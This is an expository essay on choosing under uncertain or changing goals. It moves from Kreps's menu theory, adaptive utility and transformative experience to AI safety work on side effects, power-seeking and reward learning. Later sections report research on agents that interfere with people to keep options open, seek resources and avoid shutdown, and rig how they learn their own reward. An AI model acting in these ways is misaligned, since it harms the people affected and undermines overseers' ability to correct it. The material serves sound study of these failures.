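Suppose the user in the running example must reserve equipment for tomorrow, when she will know what the new project is worth. Reserving equipment for only one job gives at most 0.5, the worth of the repair. If she reserves equipment for both, she can wait and choose the better job, which gives 0.66, the same as a perfect answer did earlier. Keeping both options is therefore worth an extra 0.16 to her. If she would learn nothing before choosing, reserving equipment for both jobs would be worth only 0.5.

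Kreps starts from a person's ranking of menus, without assuming any probabilities. The ranking must be complete and transitive, and she must never prefer a menu to a larger one that contains it. If adding some items to a menu makes no difference to her, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first must make no difference either. For example, answering letters is worth at most 0.4, so adding it to a menu with the repair makes no difference, even if the menu also has the project.

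For a finite number of items, Kreps proved that a ranking satisfies these conditions if and only if there are possible future states of mind s and utilities U(x, s) such that she ranks menus by

V(menu) = Σ max U(x, s).

The maximum is over the items x on the menu, and the sum is over the states of mind. In the example, U already includes the probabilities, so the two maxima are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which add up to 0.66. The options a person keeps available may therefore show that she expects her wishes to vary, even if she cannot say what she will want.

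Her choices do not reveal the probabilities, because 0.36 could be 0.4 × 0.9 or 0.8 × 0.45. The same ambiguity between probability and scale arises when an agent averages over utility functions. Kreps's second condition also excludes people who fear temptation. Someone who wants to eat healthily may prefer a restaurant that serves no cake. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer later developed a theory for such preferences.

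### Agents that preserve future tasks

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). Their agent gets extra reward for remaining able to complete tasks it might get later. Suppose a quick repair is worth 1 but uses up the solvent that the new project needs, while a slower repair is worth 0.9 and saves the solvent. If the ability to do the project later adds 0.3, the agent chooses the slower repair, for a total of 1.2 rather than 1.

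This reward can also make the agent interfere with other people. If a colleague is about to use the solvent, the agent can earn the 0.3 by hiding it from her. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a dish of sushi travels on a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, and the agent has a reason to take it off the belt to keep it available. They propose rewarding the ability to do a future task only if the task would also have been possible had the agent followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. If the agent had done nothing, the colleague would have used the solvent, so hiding it earns nothing. They prove that in deterministic environments this removes the incentive to interfere, but the proof does not extend to environments with chance events.

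Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a related method in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). The agent learns long-term values Qᵢ for a set of auxiliary rewards as well as for its main task. Apart from a scaling factor, it then maximises

r(s, a) − λ Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

The penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue each auxiliary reward, compared with doing nothing at that step. In small grid worlds, even randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent many side effects. This helps when future goals are unknown, because one irreversible action often affects many goals.

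### When flexibility rewards inaction or control

Keeping options open can leave the user worse off. In the menu example, paying 0.20 to reserve both kinds of equipment would leave the user with 0.46, less than the 0.5 from reserving the repair equipment alone. An agent that gives too much weight to future tasks may never use the solvent. Many of those tasks may also be ones nobody will ever want, so the designer needs some idea of which are likely, even if she does not know their values.

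Comparing actions with doing nothing also biases the agent toward inaction. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) point out in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* that if an agent has dozens of objectives and judges each action by its worst effect, doing nothing will usually score best. For example, an action with an independent 10% chance of harming each of 30 objectives has only a 4% chance of harming none. Their remedy is the curved scoring described earlier, under which a large benefit can outweigh a slight harm. With Turner and colleagues' method, a designer can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Neither remedy helps if inaction is dangerous, as it is for the driver of a moving car. In such cases, the baseline should be a safe policy, such as pulling over.

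An agent preparing for any possible task also has a reason to gather money and equipment and to avoid being switched off. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues measure power by how well an agent could do on average across many possible rewards, which is close to what a bonus for future tasks encourages. They prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies for most rewards tend to keep more options available. Krakovna and colleagues' baseline limits the incentive to gather resources, because the agent gets no credit for tasks that only its own acquisitions make possible. Attainable utility preservation penalises gains in ability as well as losses, so taking the only key to the laboratory can be penalised as much as losing it. But this also discourages harmless gains, such as learning to use a new tool.

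Both methods measure what the agent will be able to do, but Kreps's argument is about what the user will be able to choose. These can conflict, since an agent can gain options by taking them from the user, for example by keeping all the keys. In *AvE* (2020), Yuqing Du and colleagues instead reward an assistant for increasing a person's ability to affect her surroundings. This fits Kreps's argument better, but it requires measuring her options, and giving one person more control may leave others with less.

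## Learning what a goal is worth by pursuing it

Someone may have to pursue a goal for a while, rather than just keep it possible, to learn what it is worth. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) quotes Herbert Simon's remark that an organism "does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese". Decision theory handles such cases well if the goal has a fixed value that pursuing it reveals. It is less helpful if the experience changes the person's preferences, or if an agent can influence what it learns about its own reward.

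### Trying the project first

If one day on the new project reveals its worth, an agent with two days left should try it first, as calculated earlier, because it can expect a total of 1.14 against 1.00 for two repairs. The first day loses 0.02 on average, but every later day gains 0.16, so the case for trying it grows with the time available. If the agent has N days and the project is good with probability q, it should try the project first when

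q > 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4N).

With one day, the project needs a 43% chance of being good. With two days it needs 27%, and with ten days 7%.

Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot developed a theory of such choices in the 1970s and called it adaptive utility. In *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (1987), they describe early exploration as an investment that pays off in information. Houlding gives the theory a formal foundation. A person's true utility for an item x depends on an unknown "state of mind" θ, and she chooses using the average

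Σ P(θ) u(x | θ).

Experience changes the probabilities P(θ), so this average can change even if her true preferences do not. (The utilities for different states of mind must share a scale, as with any average over rival utilities.)

In Houlding's example, someone chooses an apple or a banana every day for n days. She knows an apple is worth 1 to her. She has never eaten a banana, which is worth 0 to her with probability p and 2 otherwise. If she always eats apples, her total is n. If she tries a banana first and then eats whichever fruit she prefers, her expected total is p(n − 1) + 2(1 − p)n, which is higher than n whenever p is below n/(n + 1). With nine days, she should try the banana unless she is at least 90% sure she will dislike it.

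Cyert and DeGroot also claimed that the prospect of learning can change a person's first choice even if she will learn the same thing whatever she chooses. Houlding thinks this is a mistake, and he is right about the fruit example, where today's choice does not limit tomorrow's. But the claim holds when the first choice limits later ones. In the earlier example of reserving equipment, the user will learn the project's worth overnight whatever she does, so she should reserve equipment for both jobs.

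There is some evidence that people explore this way. Houlding describes Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane's study of laundry detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model in which shoppers consider what they will learn from trying a brand fitted the data slightly better than one in which they consider only the next purchase. The estimates also suggested that shoppers avoid unfamiliar brands because they dislike uncertainty about them.

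*Adaptive utility and trial aversion* (Houlding and Coolen, 2011) calls a similar reluctance trial aversion. Houlding's thesis defines someone as trial averse towards an item if its utility in her average state of mind is higher than its average utility. Suppose her state of mind, θ, is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, an apple is worth 1, and a banana is worth ln(θ/2) + 1. In her average state, θ = 2, the banana is also worth 1, but its average utility is only 0.90, so she chooses the apple. This definition is weak because the numbers 1, 2 and 3 are only labels. If the analyst labelled each state of mind with the banana's utility in that state, the trial aversion would disappear, although her choice would be the same.

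### Which unknown goal to investigate first

An agent with several unexamined goals also has to decide where to start. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a version of this problem in which a searcher, Pandora, faces closed boxes that each contain an unknown reward. Opening a box has a cost and may take time. She can open the boxes in any order and stop at any point, but she keeps only the best reward she has found. Comparing every plan becomes impractical as the number of boxes grows, but Weitzman proved that she needs only one number for each box, its reservation price, to find the best plan.

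To find this number, imagine that Pandora has only one closed box and a sure reward of z. She can take z now, or pay c to open the box and then take whichever reward is better. The reservation price is the z at which she is indifferent:

z = −c + β E[max(x, z)].

Here x is the reward in the box and β discounts for the delay. Without a delay, β is 1 and the equation becomes c = E[max(x − z, 0)]. The cost of opening the box then equals the average amount by which its contents exceed z, counting zero when they do not. Pandora should always open the closed box with the highest reservation price, and stop once she has found a reward higher than the reservation price of every box still closed.

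Weitzman's example is a firm that can research two ways of making the same product more cheaply. It will use only one of them, and the interest rate is 10% per period.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research | 15 | 20 |
| Time needed | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 |
| Expected value if researched alone | 55.5 | 19.7 |
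| Reservation price | 55.8 | 58.0 |

Alpha's reservation price, z, lies between 55 and 100, so a firm that could fall back on z would keep alpha's result only if it were 100. This means z = −15 + (0.5 × 100 + 0.5z)/1.1, which gives 55.8. For omega, z = −20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8z)/1.21, which gives 58.0. The firm should therefore research omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker and safer and has higher expected savings. If omega succeeds, the firm can stop without paying for alpha, and if omega fails, alpha is still available. Starting with omega has an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. If the firm could research only one technology, it should choose alpha.

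Now suppose the agent in the running example can pay c for a study that reveals the project's worth before it chooses a job for the day. The project's reservation price is 0.9 − 2.5c, which exceeds the repair's 0.5 if c is below 0.16, the value of a perfect answer. The reservation price would be the same if a poor project were worth −10 instead of 0.2, because the agent would find out in time to avoid it.

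An agent that learns by doing the project has no such protection. It has to live through the poor result, but it also gets some reward on each day of the trial, whereas Pandora gets nothing until she stops. John Gittins found a rule for this kind of problem in the 1970s. For each activity, the agent finds the sure daily reward m at which it would be indifferent between receiving m for ever and starting the activity with the option of switching to m later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the equation for the project is

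m/0.1 = 0.48 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6m)/0.1,

so m is about 0.81. An agent with an endless future should therefore try the project even if a repair were worth 0.80 a day.

Weitzman's proof also assumes that opening one box gives no information about the others. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that simple reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of learning rules.

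### When a trial is irreversible or misleading

The case for trying the project depends on the agent being able to stop. If starting commits the agent to both days, its expected total is 0.96, which is less than it would expect from two repairs. If the agent can stop but loses something by doing so, such as a deposit on equipment, trying the project is worthwhile only if that loss is below about 0.23. If a poor project would wreck the workshop, leaving the agent unable to do anything on the second day, the expected total from starting is only 0.84.

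Feedback can also be wrong. Houlding points out that someone who dislikes her first banana may not know whether it was ripe. If the agent's impression after a day on the project is right 80% of the time, trying the project still gives an expected total of 1.07 over two days. The trial stops being worthwhile when the impression is right less than about 59% of the time.

Some goals, such as learning a musical instrument, are unpleasant to pursue at first. Suppose a good project seems poor on its first day with probability 0.7, while a poor project always does. After a bad first day, the project still has a 32% chance of being good. If only one day is left, the agent should go back to repairs, so it will abandon seven good projects out of ten. If two or more days are left and a second day would reveal whether the project is good, the agent should continue, because 32% is above the 27% chance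 needed to justify continuing. An agent that treats a bad first day as proof of a poor project will give up in both cases.

An agent that underrates a good project may never discover its mistake, because it will stop and get no more evidence. If it overrates a poor project, it will continue and soon find out. Jerker Denrell and James March called this bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will not sit on a cold one either.

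### How badly people predict what they will value

Trials would matter less if people could predict how they would feel after reaching or missing a goal. Psychologists call such predictions affective forecasts and have found large errors in them. Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1998) asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the first few years after getting or failing to get tenure, a permanent post. They predicted about 5.9 on a seven-point scale if they got it and 3.4 if they did not. Among former assistant professors whose tenure had been decided in the previous five years, those who got it averaged about 5.2 and those who did not averaged 4.7. The two groups were different people, so the study didn't compare anyone's prediction with their own later happiness.

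Similar mistakes affect the health utilities discussed earlier. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) had 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people record their moods on handheld computers when prompted at intervals for a week. The two groups' moods were similar, but the healthy people had expected life on dialysis to be far worse. A utility that healthy volunteers give for an unfamiliar illness may therefore reflect a bad forecast, even if the interviewer's method is perfect.

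People also tend to assume that their future tastes will resemble their present ones, which economists call projection bias. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) asked office workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later, at a time of day when they would probably be either hungry or full.

| When choosing | Chose an unhealthy snack if they would be hungry on delivery | Chose an unhealthy snack if they would be full on delivery |
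|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

The workers allowed for their future hunger, but their choices also depended heavily on how hungry they were when choosing, which should have been irrelevant. Michael Conlin, Ted O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang (2007) found the same bias in catalogue orders for winter clothing. Customers were about 4% more likely to return an item if the weather was 30°F colder on the day they ordered it.

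George Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin describe this bias with a simple formula:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × future utility + α × present utility.

Suppose a day on the project is worth 0.2 to the user now, because she lacks the skills for it, but will be worth 0.9 after some practice. If α is 0.6, she predicts 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48 and wrongly chooses the repair. Asking her again will not help, because she will make the same mistake.

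The size of the errors in affective forecasts is in dispute. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that much of the apparent error arises because people predict how they will feel about an event, but researchers later ask how they feel in general. When the later question also concerned the event, the predictions were much more accurate. Gilbert and Wilson replied that the error remains in studies without this mismatch. Happiness is also not the same as utility. A professor may reasonably prefer tenure even if it will not make her happier, because she cares about the research it allows.

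### Paul's argument about transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences create a deeper problem than inaccurate forecasts. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. All her friends who have done it say that it is wonderful, but that a mere human cannot understand what it is like. Her main real example is having a first child. Her argument has roughly these steps:

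1. People normally make such choices by imagining what each possible life would be like for them and choosing the one with the highest expected "subjective value".
2. To give a life a subjective value, a person has to know what living it would be like.
3. Some experiences are so new that nobody can know what they are like without having them. Paul calls these epistemically transformative.
4. A person facing such an experience therefore cannot choose rationally in the normal way.
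5. Some experiences are also personally transformative, which means that they change what a person cares about most. Even if she could foresee her new preferences, she would have no rule for deciding whether those or her present ones should determine the choice.

The third step is plausible, since someone who has never tasted durian will not learn its taste from a description. But the first two steps are open to challenge. Prospective parents may care about the child's life as well as their own experience. A person may also know how good something would be for her without knowing what it would be like. For example, a patient can know that an anaesthetic will spare her pain without knowing how it feels to wake up from one.

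Paul proposes that people should choose according to whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. This fits many people's reasons for having children or emigrating, but it does not help someone choose between two lives that are equally new to her.

### Relying on other people's experience

Elizabeth Harman and others reply that testimony can provide the missing information. Someone without children can ask parents, especially parents like herself. Gilbert and colleagues (2009) found that another person's report can predict enjoyment better than imagination does. They asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a speed date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and profile, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him. The second group's errors were about half as large, although most of the women had expected the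 profile to be more useful.

Paul objects that average results may not apply to a particular person, and that someone who follows them against her own sense of what she wants gives up control of her life. The first objection justifies using a wider probability distribution, but not ignoring the evidence. The second is stronger for a choice such as parenthood than for a speed date, but many people would still prefer following advice to a good life over relying on their imagination and ending up with a bad one.

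Testimony is less useful when the experience changes people's preferences. Parents may say they are glad they had children, and people without children may be equally glad they didn't. Harman herself has argued that "I'll be glad I did it" is often a poor reason for a choice, because a person may end up glad whichever option she takes. The vampires' enthusiasm for being vampires does not show that a human has reason to become one.

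### Weighing present and future selves

Richard Pettigrew replies that uncertainty about one's own future utilities is the same kind of uncertainty as any other. If the user doesn't know whether she will value the project at 0.2 or 0.9, she can give each possibility a probability and choose by the mean, as in the running example, without knowing what either experience would be like. This is essentially adaptive utility, and it seems a good answer to the first four steps of Paul's argument, as long as she can judge the range of possible values.

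The fifth step remains, because probabilities do not determine whose preferences should count. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes choosing by a weighted average of the utilities of one's past, present and future selves. Suppose the user knows that a day on the project is worth 0.2 to her now but she will come to value it at 0.9 if she starts. A repair is worth 0.5 to her throughout. If her future self has weight w and her present self 1 − w, the project is worth 0.2 + 0.7w, which is more than the repair if w is above 3/7, or about 43%.

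Past selves can matter too. Someone who spent ten years training as a doctor may feel she owes something to the self who made that sacrifice, even if medicine no longer interests her. Pettigrew thinks rationality permits many ways of weighting the selves, so the method makes their disagreement explicit without settling it. The method also needs a common scale for the selves' utilities.

Giving a lot of weight to future selves has a further danger. Suppose a drug would make the user value counting blades of grass at 1. If her future self had a weight of 0.9 and her present self valued the activity at 0, taking the drug and counting grass would score 0.9, well above the repair. Most people would refuse the drug. They could do so by giving little weight to selves that arise in the wrong way, but then they would need a separate account of which changes are acceptable.

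A simpler approach is to ignore changes in preference until they happen. Houlding describes Hans Witsenhausen's method of "assumed permanence", in which a person acts as if her present preferences will last and reconsiders before each new decision. She doesn't have to predict how she will change, but she may make early commitments that are hard to reverse, such as selling a cello that she would later have loved to play.

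### Callard on aspiration

Paul's examples are single, dramatic decisions. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard points out that people usually acquire new values through many small steps. In one of her examples, a student takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. For now, she may have to promise herself chocolate to sit through a symphony. She has some idea that the music is worth loving, but she knows that her idea is incomplete.

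Callard calls the student's reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a value she cannot yet fully appreciate. Her present enjoyment is too small to explain why she is listening, and she cannot yet describe the enjoyment she hopes for. She regards her boredom as a fault to overcome, not as evidence that the music is worth little. She is partly using the music to judge herself, unlike the agent that tries the project for a day and uses the result to judge the project.

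This account convincingly describes how people learn to value music, friendship or parenthood. It explains why someone may sensibly persist after a bad start, but not how long she should. A recruit to a cult may also regard her doubts as a fault to overcome and feel grateful afterwards. To tell whether she is learning what something is worth or being indoctrinated, she needs some evidence that does not come from her changed preferences, such as whether people who left the group still think well of it.

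### Does a new goal already have a utility?

Aspiration raises the question of whether the student had anything to discover. In one online discussion of novel goals, a participant argued that a person's utility function already assigns a value to every goal, including goals she has never thought of, and that she can treat her uncertainty about that value like any other uncertainty. Another participant replied by comparing a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and lead his clan, with a mathematician, who wants to prove abstract conjectures. The same person could have become either, depending on his upbringing and surroundings. On this view, it makes no sense to say that the hunter "really" wants to prove theorems and just doesn't know it.

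A defender of fixed utility can include the circumstances in the outcome. The function might give theorems a high value for someone with a mathematical education and a low value for someone without one. This makes the function consistent, but the hunter still has to decide whether to get the education, and he can't determine from the two conditional values which way of life to prefer. The first participant's advice therefore works for the banana, whose taste is a fact about the eater as she is now, but works badly for a goal that a person will value only if she pursues it.

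Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes a related puzzle about final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. Learning means adjusting in response to errors, and an error exists only relative to a standard. So if an agent learns a goal by adjusting it towards some standard, that standard seems to be its real final goal. For example, a chess program can learn to value its queen only because it already values winning.

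Petersen discusses an answer from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagines telling an agent to pursue whatever goal he has written in a sealed envelope. The agent's final goal never changes, but its beliefs about that goal can. Dewey's value learner works this way. Such an agent may be tempted into what Petersen calls "thinkful wishing", which means adjusting its goals to fit the facts, like the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. If the agent's own actions affect which goal it ends up with, it has a reason to acquire one that is easy to satisfy.

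### Agents that steer what they learn

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse this temptation in an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. The agent takes a fixed number of actions and makes an observation after each. The complete record is a history h. A learning process is any rule that gives each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h) once the history is complete. The value of a policy π is

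Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R(h),

which has the same form as Dewey's formula. The agent scores each history by the reward function it will have learnt by the end, so it can gain either by doing well under a given reward function or by ending up with a more generous one.

In the main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever career the parent names. Succeeding as a banker brings a reward of 10, and succeeding as a doctor brings a reward of 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child asks the mother and learns nothing, because choosing the parent determined the answer.

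The child will even accept a guaranteed loss to get the preferred answer. Suppose asking the mother subtracts 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because that brings 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father brings only 1, even though both a banker and a doctor would have been better off asking the father.

### Two conditions on the learning process

Armstrong and colleagues propose two conditions to prevent such behaviour. One is that the learning process be unriggable, meaning that the agent cannot change its expected result. At every stage, the average of the reward functions the process might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, must be the same for every policy. The earlier value learner met this condition when it used a proper prior and Bayes' rule, so it gained nothing by asking a leading question.

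The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable. The correct reward function must depend only on facts about the environment, and the agent's actions may affect only how much it finds out about those facts. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) for each possible environment μ such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it gets a reward if the other side wins instead. Whether or not it swaps them, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap the rewards, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning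 one.

Whether the career example meets these conditions depends on what the child believes about the parents. If the child is certain that they agree but doesn't know which career they favour, asking either one reveals the same fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child believes each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other, the child cannot make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask. The process is then unriggable, but the choice of parent still affects the result whenever they disagree.

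Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than another under every candidate reward function. They also prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has the same expected reward function after each history as some uninfluenceable process. However, the equivalent process can assign reward functions that nobody wanted, even though the averages are correct. In the example of the two independent parents, it assigns 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's when both parents would say "banker".

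### Learning from what would have happened

Their remedy is to base the reward on what would have happened under a fixed default policy. They illustrate this with three instructions an agent might be given. If it must pursue the goal that was written in an envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence that goal. If it must pursue the goal that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. If it must pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope had it never been switched on, it can still write in the envelope, but it would learn nothing about its goal by doing so.

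They tested this idea in a small grid world based on the career example. The agent can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step subtracts 0.1, and the father is closer than the mother. An ordinary agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, and weights the two careers equally if it asks neither. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to visit the mother, so its correct career is whatever she would say. Both agents' scores in the table are based on her answer.

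| What the agent believes beforehand | Ordinary agent | Its score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but the answer is unknown | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

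In the first case, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it can already predict, because only the visit changes its reward function. The second case is more worrying. The agent knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids both and stays undecided, which lets it count half of the banker's 10. It calculates that it earns 4.9, but its true score is −0.1. In the third case, the father is a quicker source of advice but is wrong half the time.

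The experiment shows the failures clearly, but it has only 12 squares and two reward functions, and its designers specified exactly what counts as asking a parent. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that defining such terms for a real agent could be very hard, and that any process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. A designer therefore has to choose between settling a great deal in advance and keeping the ability to correct the agent later. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some "almost unriggable" process could be a compromise.

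The default policy is hard to choose when pursuing a goal changes the person who values it. Suppose the user will value the project only if she spends a month on it. The agent will learn that the project is worth little to her if the default is that nobody switches the agent on and she never starts, but that it is worth a lot if the default includes a month's trial. Both learning processes are uninfluenceable, since the agent cannot affect what would have happened under either default. But the designer who picks the default also picks which of the user's possible selves the agent will serve, much as someone setting Pettigrew's weights would. The user could make that choice herself before the agent starts, but she would have to use her present preferences.
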